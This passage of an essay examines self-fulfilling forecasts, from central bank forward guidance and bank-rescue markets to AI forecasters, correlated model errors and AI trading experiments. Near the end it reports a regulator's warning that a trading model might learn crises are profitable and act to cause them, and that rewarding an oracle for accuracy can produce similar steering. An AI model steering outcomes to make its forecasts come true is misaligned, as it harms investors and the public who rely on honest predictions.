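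Supervisors can tell the two cases apart only with information of their own. If their estimate of the unaided value is never off by more than $8, it will be between $32 and $48 for the weak bank and between $52 and $68 for the strong one. If it can be off by $12, an estimate of $50 fits both. Bond and colleagues prove that supervisors can't reliably make the right decision from prices if their own information is too imprecise, even when the market knows the bank's condition perfectly. If their information is only moderately precise, the share price may lead them to rescue banks that don't need it.

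*Using Market Prices as a Guide for Government Intervention* (Bond and Goldstein, 2009) shows that speculators may also have less incentive to trade on their information, and so reveal it, when a government uses prices to decide whether to intervene. For example, a trader who sells a weak bank's shares, hoping to buy them back for less, will lose money if the falling price prompts a rescue.

An AI forecast that a bank has a 5% chance of failing is ambiguous in the same way as the $60 share price. The bank may be sound, or it may be weak and likely to be rescued. A regulator that dismissed its own examiners because the oracle was more accurate would lose the information it needed to tell these cases apart.

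Bond and colleagues suggest, as one remedy, a market in contracts that pay out if supervisors intervene. If the shares cost $60 and the price of these contracts shows that traders expect a rescue, the bank is the weak one. An oracle could similarly publish the chance of a rescue alongside the chance of failure. But if supervisors used the published chance of a rescue to decide whether to rescue the bank, the oracle would be predicting a decision that depended on its own prediction.

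## What did central banks learn from publishing forecasts?

Central banks forecast inflation and growth, and people's reactions to those forecasts help determine both. Central banks also set short-term interest rates, so they can always make a forecast of their own rate come true, even if that would be bad policy. Over the past thirty years, most central banks have gone from saying almost nothing to publishing a great deal, though the US Federal Reserve began to publish less in 2026.

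### From secrecy to published rate paths

Before February 1994, the Federal Reserve did not announce its interest-rate decisions, and traders inferred them from its dealings in the money market. Its first statement announced its first rate increase in five years. Investors had not expected the increase, and the Dow fell 2.4% that day (Rugaber, 2026, *New Fed Chair Kevin Warsh’s decision to drop forward guidance*).

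One reason for greater openness was accountability. In the 1990s many governments made their central banks independent and gave them an inflation target. A change in interest rates takes a year or more to have its main effect on inflation, so a bank has to act on a forecast, and publishing the forecast lets legislators and voters see why it acted. The Bank of England began publishing inflation forecasts in 1993. New Zealand's central bank went further in 1997 by publishing a forecast of its own interest rate, and Norway and Sweden followed in the 2000s. Since 2012 the Fed has published the "dot plot", an anonymous chart of where each of its policymakers thinks the rate should be at the end of this year and the next few.

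The other reason was influence. A central bank controls the rate on overnight loans, but families and companies mostly borrow for years. Roughly,

two-year interest rate = average overnight rate expected over the two years + a premium for risk.

Suppose the overnight rate is 0.1%, and investors expect it to average 0.1% in the first year and 1.1% in the second. Ignoring the premium, the two-year rate is 0.6%. If the bank says the overnight rate will stay at 0.1% for both years and investors believe it, the two-year rate drops to 0.1%, even though the bank has not changed the overnight rate. Economists call such statements forward guidance.

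Guidance became especially important after the 2008 financial crisis, when the Fed's rate was close to zero and could hardly go lower. The Kent Clark Center's *The Fed's New Approach* notes that in the 2010s, strong guidance that rates would stay low for a long time helped bring down longer-term rates.

### A forecast or a promise?

In August 2011 the Fed announced that economic conditions were "likely to warrant" exceptionally low rates until at least mid-2013. Private forecasters had typically expected the first rate rise within about a year, but after the announcement they expected it to take nearly two years or more. They clearly believed the Fed, but they could have interpreted its statement in two different ways.

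Jeffrey Campbell and three colleagues at the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago named the two meanings in *Macroeconomic Effects of Federal Reserve Forward Guidance* (2012). Delphic guidance, named after the oracle at Delphi, is a forecast of the economy and of how the bank will probably respond. Odyssean guidance, named after Odysseus, who had his crew tie him to the mast so that he could hear the Sirens without steering towards them, is a promise to act in a certain way even if the bank later regrets it.

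Suppose a bank announces that its rate will be a point lower than investors expected for the next two years. Listeners who hear a promise expect cheaper borrowing, and raise their forecasts of growth by, say, 0.5 points. Listeners who hear a forecast conclude that the bank has seen a weak economy coming, and on balance they cut their forecasts by 0.5 points. If a share φ of the audience hears a forecast, the average change is

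0.5 − φ.

The announcement helps the economy if φ is below a half and harms it if φ is above a half. Investors expect lower rates in both cases, so the bank can't tell from interest rates alone which message people received.

Campbell and colleagues found signs of the second reading in US data. When the Fed unexpectedly signalled lower rates, private forecasters tended to raise their unemployment forecasts, although a promise of low rates should have led them to do the opposite. Philippe Andrade and three colleagues later studied individual forecasters in 2011 and 2012, when the Fed was giving dates for how long it expected to keep rates low. The forecasters largely agreed that rates would stay low but disagreed about why. Some were optimistic because they expected the Fed to keep rates lower than the economy required, while others were pessimistic because they expected the economy to be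 weak enough to need low rates.

The confusion is hard to remove, because central banks want the benefits of a promise without being stuck with it. A simple way to describe this is

rate set = best rate + k × (announced rate − best rate),

where the best rate is the one the bank would choose if it had announced nothing, and k is how far it feels bound by what it announced. With k = 0 the guidance is purely Delphic, and with k = 1 it is a binding promise. Suppose the bank announces 0.1%, the economy recovers faster than expected, and the best rate turns out to be 2.1%. A bank with k = 0.5 will set 1.1%, a full point too low. A believable promise of that later mistake is what lowers borrowing costs earlier, when the economy is weak. But once the recovery arrives the bank has already had the benefit, so it is tempted to let k fall to zero, and sensible listeners know this.

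Here, the slope of the response function, k, is how much the bank's own rate changes for each one-point change in its forecast of that rate. If k = 1, every forecast is a fixed point, meaning that the bank would set whatever rate it had forecast. A perfect record of predicting its own rate would then be no evidence that the bank understood the economy.

The Fed's dates turned out to be too early. It moved the date from mid-2013 to late 2014 and then to mid-2015, but didn't raise its rate until December 2015. In December 2012 it replaced the date with conditions, saying it would keep its rate near zero at least as long as unemployment was above 6.5% and expected inflation stayed below 2.5%. People could then apply the rule themselves when the news changed.

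### Does a rate announcement reveal what the bank knows?

Even an announcement without guidance might act as a forecast. If the Fed raises its rate by more than investors expected, they may conclude that it has seen evidence of a stronger economy. Economists call this the information effect and disagree about whether it is large.

Emi Nakamura and Jón Steinsson's *High-Frequency Identification of Monetary Non-Neutrality* (2018) made the best-known case that Fed announcements change what people believe about the economy. They measured how interest-rate futures moved from ten minutes before each announcement to twenty minutes after it. So little else happens in half an hour that the move should reflect the announcement. They compared these surprises with changes in Blue Chip, a monthly survey of professional forecasts of the US economy. A surprise that raised the one-year interest rate by one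 percentage point went with an increase of about one point in expected growth over the next year, with a standard error of about a third of a point, whereas standard theory predicts a decrease. They estimated that roughly two-thirds of the effect of a typical surprise on real interest rates came from what it led people to believe about the economy.

Michael Bauer and Eric Swanson challenged this in *An Alternative Explanation for the "Fed Information Effect"* (2023). The change in interest rates is measured over half an hour, but the change in survey forecasts is measured over a month, during which plenty of public news arrives. Suppose a strong jobs report comes out after one survey and before the Fed's meeting. Forecasters raise their growth forecasts because of it, and the Fed responds to it more strongly than investors expected. The interest rate surprise and the higher forecasts then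 appear together, even if no forecaster learned anything from the Fed.

An invented example shows that this could produce Nakamura and Steinsson's number. Suppose a surprise rise of one point really lowers growth forecasts by 0.5 points. Measure the month's news n so that its variance is 1, and suppose each unit of good news raises growth forecasts by 0.12 points and adds 0.04 points to the Fed's surprise. The rest of the surprise is unrelated to the news and has a standard deviation of 0.04. A researcher who leaves out the news will estimate

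slope = −0.5 + 0.12 × Cov(n, surprise) / Var(surprise)
= −0.5 + 0.12 × 0.04 / 0.0032 = 1.0.

The true effect is negative, but the estimate is positive because it mixes foresight with influence, as the cotton bureau's track record did.

When Bauer and Swanson added measures of the month's news to the regressions, the puzzling results shrank towards zero or changed to the sign that standard theory predicts. They also asked the Blue Chip forecasters how they respond to Fed announcements. Most said they either left their growth forecasts alone or changed them in the direction the theory predicts. Share prices are also consistent with the theory, since they usually fall after a surprise rise in rates, whereas a strong enough signal of good times would push them up.

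Bauer and Swanson make the stronger case about professional forecasters in the United States, who see most of the data that the Fed sees. But an information effect may still appear when a central bank talks mainly about the economy. Kurt Lunsford (2020) compared two periods in the early 2000s. In the first, the Fed's guidance covered only risks to the economy, and reactions looked like an information effect. In August 2003 the Fed began to indicate what it planned to do with interest rates, and reactions became conventional. The periods were short and the economy differed between them, but the comparison suggests that a bank's wording can influence whether people hear news about the economy or about policy.

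### What households take in

Unlike professional forecasters, who read every Fed statement, most households read none. In *Monetary Policy Communications and Their Effects on Household Inflation Expectations* (2022), Olivier Coibion, Yuriy Gorodnichenko and Michael Weber tested how reading the Fed's communications would change households' expectations. They surveyed nearly 20,000 Americans in 2018, when inflation was close to 2% but people on average expected considerably more. Each person first forecast inflation. The researchers then showed randomly chosen groups different information, such as the Fed's inflation target, its inflation forecast, its full policy statement or a newspaper article about its latest meeting, and asked everyone for a forecast again.

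One sentence stating the 2% target lowered people's inflation expectations by about as much as the full statement did. The newspaper article had only about half the effect, apparently because people found newspapers less credible. The effects had largely faded six months later.

Because the researchers assigned the messages at random, the experiment can separate the messages' influence from the central bank's foresight, which the studies of Fed announcements can't easily do. It also shows that households can learn from a central bank when the message is short and reaches them directly. But each participant read the message alone, so the experiment could not measure any extra effect of knowing that everyone else had read it too.

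### Australia's "2024 at the earliest"

The Reserve Bank of Australia learned that when a forecast includes a date, people can overlook the conditions attached to it. In November 2020, during the pandemic, the bank cut its interest rate to 0.1%. It said it would not raise the rate until inflation was sustainably within its target range of 2% to 3%, and from February 2021 it added that it did not expect inflation to meet this condition until "2024 at the earliest".

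The bank also backed the forecast with money. Since March 2020 it had been buying government bonds to hold down the three-year interest rate, aiming for about 0.1% from November 2020. These purchases signaled to investors that the bank expected to keep its own rate at that level for about three years, and it would lose money on the bonds if it raised the rate sooner.

Inflation then rose sooner than the bank had forecast. Figures published on 27 October 2021 showed underlying inflation had returned to the target range. Traders sold the bonds, the bank did not step in to buy them, and the yield it had been holding at 0.1% rose above 0.7% within days. On 2 November it formally abandoned the yield target and dropped the reference to 2024. It raised its interest rate in May 2022, when inflation had reached 5.1%, and by November 2023 the rate was 4.35%.

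The bank arguably kept its promise, since inflation was well above 2% before it raised the rate, but its forecast was wrong. Many Australians had taken the date as a promise, and some had taken out large mortgages because of it. In November 2022 the governor, Philip Lowe, apologised to people who had relied on the guidance when they borrowed.

The bank published reviews of both policies in 2022. It said that the end of the yield target had been disorderly and had damaged the bank's reputation. It also found that the public had paid more attention to the date in the guidance than to the conditions. It decided that in future it would not always give guidance, would usually keep it qualitative, and would save stronger forms for exceptional circumstances.

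The forecast may also have contributed to its own error. People who expected three more years of low interest rates had a reason to borrow and spend, and their spending would have added to inflation and brought the first rate rise forward. The bank partly intended this, since it wanted inflation to recover. But this effect can explain only a small part of the error, because inflation rose at about the same time in countries whose central banks had made no such forecast.

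### Scenarios at the Bank of England

The Bank of England had a different problem because its inflation forecasts assume that its own interest rate, Bank Rate, will follow the path financial markets expect. If a forecast shows inflation ending well below the 2% target, readers can infer that the bank thinks the market's path is too high.

In November 2022, markets expected Bank Rate to peak at about 5.25%. The Bank of England forecast that if rates followed this path, inflation would fall to about zero within three years, and it told investors plainly that it expected a lower peak. But inflation stayed higher than the Bank had forecast, and by August 2023 the Bank had raised Bank Rate to 5.25%.

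The Bank of England asked Ben Bernanke, a former Fed chairman, to review its forecasting after inflation rose far above its predictions. In his April 2024 report, he advised the bank to give less emphasis to its central forecast and to drop its fan charts, which surround the forecast with shaded bands. The width of the bands shows how uncertain the forecast is, but not what might go wrong or what the bank would do about it. Bernanke recommended publishing scenarios that describe how the economy might develop under different assumptions and how the bank might respond.

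In May 2025 the Bank of England published two scenarios beside its forecast. In one, uncertainty made households and companies spend less, so inflation was lower. In the other, wages and prices kept pushing each other up, so inflation lasted longer. Since November 2025 each member of the rate-setting committee has also published a short explanation of their vote. According to the bank's *Forecast Evaluation Report* (2026), the main forecast used to represent the committee's "best collective judgement" and is now a baseline that a majority considers reasonable.

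In his review, Bernanke also recommended that staff regularly explain their large errors, and the same report is one of the first results. In late 2022 inflation peaked at 11.1%, more than eight points above the bank's forecasts from the middle of 2021. Staff recalculated those forecasts using the energy prices that followed, and found that energy accounted for about half of the error. Other global developments accounted for most of the rest. Neither could fully explain why inflation then stayed high, and after 2022 the bank's forecasts for inflation and wages were repeatedly too low. But over the past decade, none of the alternatives that staff tested, including outside forecasters and several statistical models, would have done better.

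The staff also had to allow for the bank's own actions when interpreting these errors. Bank Rate rose by more than the forecasts had assumed, which held inflation down. Without that response, inflation would have been even higher and the errors larger, so a simple comparison of forecasts with outcomes would have made the forecasts look more accurate than they were.

Nobody can check a scenario, or any other conditional forecast, if its conditions never arise. So the bank still needs its baseline, partly because staff learn from the errors in it.

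### The Federal Reserve breaks with guidance

The Fed, by contrast, gave less guidance at its meeting on 17 June 2026, the first under its new chairman, Kevin Warsh. It left its rate at 3.5% to 3.75%. Its statement was 132 words long, down from 341 in April, and gave no hint about future rates. The new dot plot had only 18 dots for the Fed's 19 policymakers because Warsh declined to submit one (Saphir, 2026, *Fed chief Warsh skips rate-path ‘dot,’ launches communications review*).

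Warsh's older complaint is that published forecasts tie policymakers down. MNI's *Warsh Could Reshape Fed On Rates, Communication* quotes his warning that policymakers can become "prisoners of their own words". In the terms above, he thinks k is well above zero even when officials intend only a forecast. Axios' *How Kevin Warsh wants to rewire Fed communications* (2026) reports that he blames this for the Fed's slow reaction to the inflation of 2021. Guidance was probably not the only cause, since central banks generally underestimated how long that inflation would last.

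His other argument is the echo problem that Morris and Shin had modelled. According to the Federal Reserve's *Transcript of Chairman Warsh's Press Conference* (2026), he called market prices probably the most important source of information for central bankers, and said the Fed blinds itself to that information when markets only reflect back what it has told them.

Rugaber reports that the S&P 500 lost 1.2% that day and the interest rate on ten-year government bonds rose from 4.43% to 4.49%. The two-year rate, which closely follows expectations of Fed policy, rose from 4.05% before the meeting to 4.16% on Thursday.

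The new style may not be to blame, because the Fed also released bad news about inflation at the same moment. Its policymakers' median forecast of inflation for 2026 had risen from 2.7% in March to 3.6%. Half of the 18 who submitted dots now expected to raise rates before the end of the year, and six of those nine expected more than one rise. investingLive's *Warsh rewrites the Fed playbook as FOMC holds rates and signals hikes* (2026) reports that the median projection for the rate at the end of the year went from 3.4% to 3.8%, which in effect changed the Fed's forecast from a cut to a rise.

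Even the shorter statement contained news about policy. The Fed's April statement had still signalled that cuts were coming, and three officials dissented because of that signal (Gioino, 2026, *For the first time since 1992, a Fed governor and president dissented*). Investors would have inferred from the signal's removal that cuts had become less likely, whatever Warsh thought of guidance in general.

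The pattern of the moves also suggests that the hawkish news, meaning news that pointed to higher rates, caused most of them. Less guidance should mainly make investors more uncertain, so that they demand a larger premium for lending over long periods. George Pearkes, a strategist quoted by Rugaber, thought this might eventually make mortgage rates a quarter of a point higher than they would otherwise be. A larger premium should show up most clearly in ten-year rates, but those rose by only 0.06 points and fell back the next day, while the two-year rate was still up by 0.11. One day can't settle the matter. A proper test would compare how much markets move around many announcements before and after the change, allowing for how much news each one contained.

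### What happened after June

Investors have not been short of hints since.

| Meeting in 2026 | Fed's rate after the meeting | What officials indicated about future rates |
|---|---|---|
| April | 3.5–3.75% | The statement signalled cuts, and three members objected |
| June | 3.5–3.75% | No signal in the statement, but nine of 18 dots showed a rise this year |
| September | 3.75–4% | Warsh refused to prejudge later decisions, but 16 of 18 dots showed at least one more rise this year |
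| October | 3.75–4% | Two members voted for an immediate rise |

Warsh gave one of the hints himself in late August, when he told a conference in Jackson Hole, Wyoming, that the Fed would "have work to do" unless it was confident that inflation was falling fast enough. Irwin (2026), in *Fed raises rates a quarter point in first move of Warsh era*, reads this as implying a rate rise. By the September meeting investors thought a rise very likely, and the Federal Reserve's *Minutes of the Federal Open Market Committee* (2026) attribute the shift in expectations partly to the Fed's own communications and partly to new inflation data. The Fed then raised its rate. Warsh had described a condition that investors could check, without giving a date or a number, which is a loose version of what the Fed did in December 2012.

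Other Fed officials have provided much of the guidance that the chairman no longer gives. In June Pearkes had predicted that their speeches would attract more attention if the chairman said less. EconoTimes' *Fed Debate Widens as Warsh Rejects Routine Forward Guidance* (2026) reports one bank economist's judgement that Fed officials spoke more in two weeks of November than in any comparable period since early 2025. One of them, Christopher Waller, said that he was leaning towards a quarter-point rise in December and that the Fed should consider half a point if monthly core inflation for October was around 0.3% or more. At the October meeting, some officials who wanted an immediate rise had been willing to wait as long as investors understood that more rises were likely, so they were relying on guidance even though their chairman rejected it.

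These months are weak evidence about whether the Fed can do without guidance. Inflation was clearly too high, so investors needed little help to work out which way rates would go. Before the October meeting, they already saw a 78% chance of a rise at the meeting due on 8 and 9 December. A harder test will come when the economy is weak, or when inflation and unemployment call for opposite changes in rates.

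### What has survived, and what remains in dispute

Nobody in this debate proposes going back to pre-1994 secrecy. Warsh still announces and explains each decision at once, and he encouraged his colleagues to keep submitting projections. Policymakers also agree about guidance more than the argument suggests. Warsh said in October that he did not believe in it "absent exigent circumstances, absent a crisis", and the Reserve Bank of Australia had reached much the same position four years earlier. In ordinary times a central bank can simply change its rate, but when it can't cut any further, a promise about the future may be the best tool it has left, and the risk of regretting it later is worth taking.

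Guidance about interest rates has done badly when tied to dates and somewhat better when tied to conditions. A bank that says it will not raise rates before 2024 is wrong as soon as inflation rises early, whereas "not until inflation is back in the target range" can remain true. But people will remember the date unless the conditions are just as prominent.

The main dispute is over how much a central bank should reveal about how it responds to news. David Andolfatto, a former Fed economist whom Rugaber interviewed, agrees with dropping guidance but thinks the Fed has to replace it with a contingency plan. Martin Barnes, in a guest essay that Kotok (2026) published in *The Fed*, disagrees. He thinks naming the levels of inflation or unemployment that would trigger a change wouldn't help, because there are always other factors to consider, and that the Fed can issue a statement to correct investors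 if they get it wrong. That statement would itself be guidance, though, so his approach reduces the need for guidance but doesn't eliminate it.

The dot plot shows forecasts without the conditions they depend on. Each dot gives the interest rate that an official thinks appropriate if the economy develops as he or she expects, but the chart doesn't link the dot to that official's forecast of the economy. Warsh also pointed out that the officials had submitted the outcome they thought most likely, which can still have less than a 50% chance of happening. He described the dots as written in pencil, with a big eraser, but a reporter told him that markets had taken them as forward guidance.

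Money and Banking's *The Fed's Five Task Forces* recommends publishing each official's rate path beside that official's forecasts of inflation, unemployment and growth. Suppose one official expects 3.1% inflation and a rate of 3.625%, while another expects 3.6% inflation and a rate of 3.875%. If both would respond to inflation in the same way, they would set the rate a quarter point higher for each extra half point of inflation, and readers could use that figure to estimate their response to an unexpected inflation report. The figure could mislead readers if the second official simply dislikes inflation more. With 18 officials and several years of projections, readers could begin to tell the two explanations apart.

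The blog also recommends that the Fed name the official behind each dot, so that people can see whose forecasts have been accurate. That would make officials more accountable, but concern for their reputations could distort their forecasts, as it does those of professional forecasters. Named officials might also be more reluctant to change their minds, which Warsh wants to avoid.

A task force on communications that Warsh set up in June is now considering these questions. The Federal Reserve's *Communications* (2026) page lists its leaders as Peter Fisher, a professor at the University of Washington; Arminio Fraga, a former head of Brazil's central bank; and Mervyn King, a former governor of the Bank of England. American Banker's *Talk less, smile more* reports that the task force should propose reforms at the end of the year. The article also quotes Donald Kohn, a former Fed vice chair,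 warning that the public and legislators can't hold the Fed to account unless they understand how it might react to new data.

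## What changes when the forecaster is an AI that many people consult?

Central banks, newsletters and rating agencies publish their forecasts. An AI oracle answers each person separately, and few users know what it told the others. Its answers can still change an outcome if many people consult it, trust it and respond in the same direction. The best AI forecasters are now accurate enough to earn that trust, and more people use AI every year. The evidence is mixed on whether users will act alike.

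### How accurate AI forecasters are

In the Metaculus Cup, run by the forecasting website Metaculus, people and AI systems compete to predict topical events. *AI Beats Humans In Predicting Future At International Competition* (NDTV, 2025) reports that the best AI, from the British start-up Mantic, finished eighth in September 2025 after forecasting 60 events. A year later, AFP reported that AI systems had taken the top two places, the first time an AI had won the cup. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reproduces standings from shortly before the end of that contest, when the leading bot had 661 points and the best human 621.

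*AI forecasting in 2026* reports that one of Metaculus's own bots came 33rd among 1,130 people in the spring cup. A high place takes persistence as well as accuracy, because points add up over many questions and most people skip some. Only 54 entrants answered more than three-quarters of the questions, and the bot also came 33rd among them.

FutureEval, another Metaculus series, gives professionals and bots the same questions, which makes the comparison fairer. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best bots. The professionals won by 0.26 points per question. If the teams were equally good, chance would produce a gap at least that large about 93% of the time.

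| Season | Bot team's average score against the professionals |
|---|---|
| Summer 2024 | −11.3 |
| Autumn 2024 | −8.9 |
| Early 2025 | −17.7 |
| Spring 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.3 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.3 |

The scores are logarithmic. On a yes-or-no question, a 20-point lead is roughly the difference between giving the actual outcome a 73% chance and a 60% chance. A 0.26-point lead is the difference between 60.2% and 60%. In the spring round, which covered 99 shared questions, Metaculus hid the professionals' forecasts so that the bots could not copy them.

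Only a few AI systems working together come close to matching professional forecasters. In the summer round, a team of all 274 bots lost to the professionals by 12 points, and four of the ten professionals beat every individual bot. Most people ask a general chatbot rather than a specialised forecasting system. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) estimates that general models are about six months behind the specialised systems.

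A separate test, ForecastBench, compares AI systems with "superforecasters", people chosen for their exceptional records. Harford's *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?* (2026) reports scores of 68.9 for superforecasters, 68.8 for the best AI systems and 62.8 for ordinary people. Perfect foresight scores 100, and answering 50% every time scores 50. The superforecasters' score is equivalent to a Brier score of about 0.097. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* warns that its superforecasters last made predictions in 2024, on different questions, so the comparison relies on a statistical adjustment.

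Some ForecastBench questions come from prediction markets, where people bet on events, and entrants can see the market price. According to *The copier line*, 442 of 527 forecasters did worse than the price they were shown, and none demonstrably beat it. A system could therefore score well by repeating the market price, and people who traded on its forecasts would be relying on a price that earlier trades had already set. Some developers say their systems beat the market. One founder told Alexander (2026), in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, that his AI had turned $35 into $2 million on the prediction market Kalshi in seven months. Such reports are a selective sample, because founders whose bots lost money have less reason to share their results.

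A bot's forecast on Metaculus has almost no effect on how many cars Tesla delivers, so these contests measure how well AI predicts events that its forecasts hardly affect. They provide little evidence of how accurate AI would be if investors acted on its answers.

### How many people ask

Use of AI is easier to count than reliance on it. *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI* (Hansen and Lee, 2025) cites a survey in which the share of American workers using language models rose from 30% in late 2024 to 45% by mid-2025. In Britain, Lloyds Banking Group reported in 2025 that 56% of adults had used AI in the past year to help manage their money, which can mean anything from budgeting to picking shares. In a survey of about 11,000 retail investors by the broker eToro, which Reuters reported in September 2025, 13% said they already used tools such as ChatGPT to choose or adjust investments,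 and about half said they would consider it.

In a 2024 survey by the Bank of England and Britain's Financial Conduct Authority, 75% of financial firms were already using some form of AI. Only 2% of the uses they described involved fully automated decisions.

There is less evidence about officials. EconoTimes' *Czech central bank AI matches economists in GDP forecasts* (2026) reports that a machine-learning model at the Czech National Bank missed quarterly growth by 0.22 percentage points on average, compared with 0.21 for the bank's economists. A bank that builds its own model doesn't share a forecaster with everyone else, so using it adds little to the risk of correlated mistakes.

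Some AI forecasts are already fully public. Bright Line Watch's *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026) shows the predictions of three AI companies beside those of experts and the Metaculus community, with the reasoning behind them.

The surveys don't show how steep the response function is, because they count someone who asks a chatbot what a bond is and someone who sells all her shares on its advice equally as users. The effect on a market depends on how much money moves on the same answer.

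### Do different models make the same mistakes?

Suppose 10,000 investors each have their own adviser, who has a 5% chance of wrongly telling them to sell. If the advisers err independently, the number of investors who sell by mistake will usually be close to 500. If all 10,000 instead consult the same model about the same news, and it has the same 5% error rate, the average is still 500, but there is a 95% chance that nobody sells by mistake and a 5% chance that everybody does, which can cause a crash that 500 sales would not.

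*Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (Nagaraj and Lee, 2026) proves a general version of this. When many AI agents share one underlying model, adding more of them doesn't reduce the risk they share. The damage is greater if the agents also respond to one another. If 4% of agents would sell on their own analysis, and each percentage point that sells leads another half a point to sell, the total is 4% / (1 − 0.5), or 8%. This is a fixed point of the same kind as the bank's. Nagaraj and Lee, who work in the Federal Reserve System, describe their numbers as illustrative and leave open how large the effects are in real markets.

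Using several companies' models would reduce the shared risk if the models erred independently. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, tested whether they do, using more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that both got a question wrong picked the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Random choice among the three wrong answers would give 33%. Models from the same company agreed more often. More accurate models made more similar mistakes, even when different companies had built them. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) concludes that counting suppliers can overstate how diverse a group of models is.

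However, random choice is a weak baseline, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others. If one wrong answer attracts 70% of those who miss a question and the other two attract 15% each, two people who both miss it will choose the same wrong answer about 54% of the time (0.7² + 0.15² + 0.15²), even if they have never met. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) makes the general point that whether models agree too much depends on how much agreement one would expect anyway, and that reasonable choices of that baseline can reverse the conclusion.

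The baseline matters even more for forecasts. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, asked GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini 568 yes-or-no questions from Metaculus. The correlation between two models' errors averaged 0.77, and Spiro describes the three as a single oracle with noise. But Spiro measured each error as the forecast minus the outcome, and both forecasts face the same outcome. Take a set of events that each have a 50% chance. Two forecasters report 50% plus a random mistake of their own, typically 20 points. Their errors will have a correlation of

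0.25 / (0.25 + 0.2²) = 0.86,

although their mistakes have nothing in common, because both forecasts are usually too low when the event happens and too high when it doesn't. A correlation of 0.77 is therefore weak evidence of shared bias. There is better evidence in the direction of the errors. All three models overestimated the chance that events would happen, by 7 to 14 percentage points on average. They were also older models, and much less accurate than the Metaculus community.

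FutureEval results suggest that the best systems still make different mistakes. In the spring round, the top bot alone scored −4.5 against the professionals, while teams of two to ten bots scored about −2. Combining forecasts would not have helped if every bot had made the same mistakes.

How much protection partial similarity leaves can be worked out. If n models are equally accurate and the correlation between any two models' mistakes is ρ, their average is as good as that of

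n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent models. Five models with a correlation of 0.5 are worth about 1.7 independent ones, and with a correlation of 0.2 they are worth 2.8.

Kim and colleagues also simulated how correlated models would affect hiring. Each of 20 firms picked a model at random and interviewed the top quarter of applicants. About 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere, compared with 0.3% if every firm had ranked applicants at random. Part of that gap reflects weak applications that any competent recruiter would reject. The rest arises because firms using correlated models tend to reject the same people. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) cites an earlier result by Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan that each firm may gain by adopting a shared algorithm, even though the firms collectively do worse than they would with noisier but independent judgements.

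### Experiments with AI traders

Similar models might still lead to calm markets if they are good at ignoring crowds. Hansen and Lee at the Federal Reserve tested this by repeating a 2009 experiment with language models in place of financial professionals. In the original, 32 professionals traded an asset of unknown value. Each received a private clue about the value and could see what earlier traders had done.

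| | Financial professionals | AI agents |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions that followed the private clue | 46–51% | 61–97% |
| Decisions that ignored it because of others' trades | about 20% | 0–9% |

The AI agents herded much less, and when they ignored their own clues, they traded against the crowd. They relied on their clues too much, since earlier trades can also contain useful information. When Hansen and Lee explained how to maximise profit, the agents followed others somewhat more, but were still reluctant to.

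This is good news about one kind of herding, but it doesn't settle whether AI advice would make trades more alike. The experimenters gave each agent its own clue. Outside the lab, thousands of customers may ask one model about the same piece of news, and its reading would become the "private" clue for all of them. They would then all trade the same way without copying one another. Hansen and Lee say they did not study this.

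They also found that the models did well when green signalled a valuable asset and red a poor one, but made few rational decisions when the colours were swapped. A habit like this, learned from human writing, could act like a shared clue and affect every user of a model at once.

Other laboratory markets give mixed results. In *LLM Agents Do Not Replicate Human Market Traders* (2025), AI traders mostly kept prices near the asset's real value and produced weaker bubbles than people do, but their final portfolios were more alike. If traders are more alike, there may be fewer buyers when most of them want to sell. *Machine Spirits* (2026) used the six-trader, 50-round market described earlier to test many more models. The models behaved very differently from one another, so an experiment with one or two models is a poor guide to a market that contains several.

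*Dissecting AI Trading* (2026) finds human-like behaviour in a simulated market made up entirely of AI traders, and shows that changing the traders' instructions can steady the market. It suggests that regulators could use such instructions as guardrails. This sensitivity to instructions is also a risk, because a company that rewrites a popular model's instructions could change how every agent that uses it trades on the same day.

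### What has happened in real markets

ChatGPT outages are an unusually clean test of how AI affects trading, because their causes have nothing to do with share prices. Qiang Cheng, Pengkai Lin and Yue Zhao found that trading in US shares fell during outages, especially in companies that had just released news, so investors were evidently trading on ChatGPT's answers. They also found early signs that prices reflected more information in the long run where investors relied on it more. AI seems to have helped investors digest news so far, but we can't tell from the outages what would happen in a panic.

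Alejandro Lopez-Lira and Yuehua Tang found that ChatGPT's reading of news headlines helped predict share returns, and that profits from trading on it shrank as more investors adopted such models. Profits from published stock-market predictors shrank in a similar way. ChatGPT's forecasts were partly self-defeating, and they made prices more accurate in the process.

Jinfei Sheng and colleagues found that hedge funds that adopted generative AI earned 2% to 4% a year more than those that didn't, after adjusting for risk. If every fund had been making the same trades, that advantage should have been hard to keep. But these were early adopters, and the advantage may not last once their competitors adopt it too.

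More worryingly, the International Monetary Fund found in October 2024 that investment funds run by AI replaced their holdings about once a month, whereas a typical actively managed share fund took more than a year. The AI funds also traded more during the market turmoil of March 2020, which might have been herding. There were few such funds, and they used older kinds of AI than today's language models.

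Regulators' warnings are mostly about what could happen. The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators internationally, said in November 2024 that widespread use of similar models and data could make markets move together more, and that firms were coming to depend on a few suppliers. The IMF expected AI to improve risk management in normal times but to make markets faster and more volatile under stress. In April 2025 the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned that firms relying on the same models might misjudge the same risks. It added that a trading model might learn that crises are profitable and act to make them more likely. Rewarding an oracle for accuracy can produce the same kind of steering. None of the three institutions blamed an actual crisis on a shared AI model.

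### How an oracle differs from a central bank

When a central bank publishes a forecast, economists can measure how prices move in the next half hour. An AI oracle answers users one at a time throughout the day, so there is no single release to measure prices around. It was already difficult to tell whether a forecast predicted an outcome or helped cause it, and this makes it considerably harder. Outsiders may not even know that anyone consulted a forecast.

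Giving people separate answers can help when forecasts are self-defeating. If a traffic forecaster announces that a side road is clear, everyone takes it and it fills up. A navigation system can send half the drivers each way and correctly predict that both routes will take 20 minutes. A central bank can't give half of a country's firms one answer and the other half a different one.

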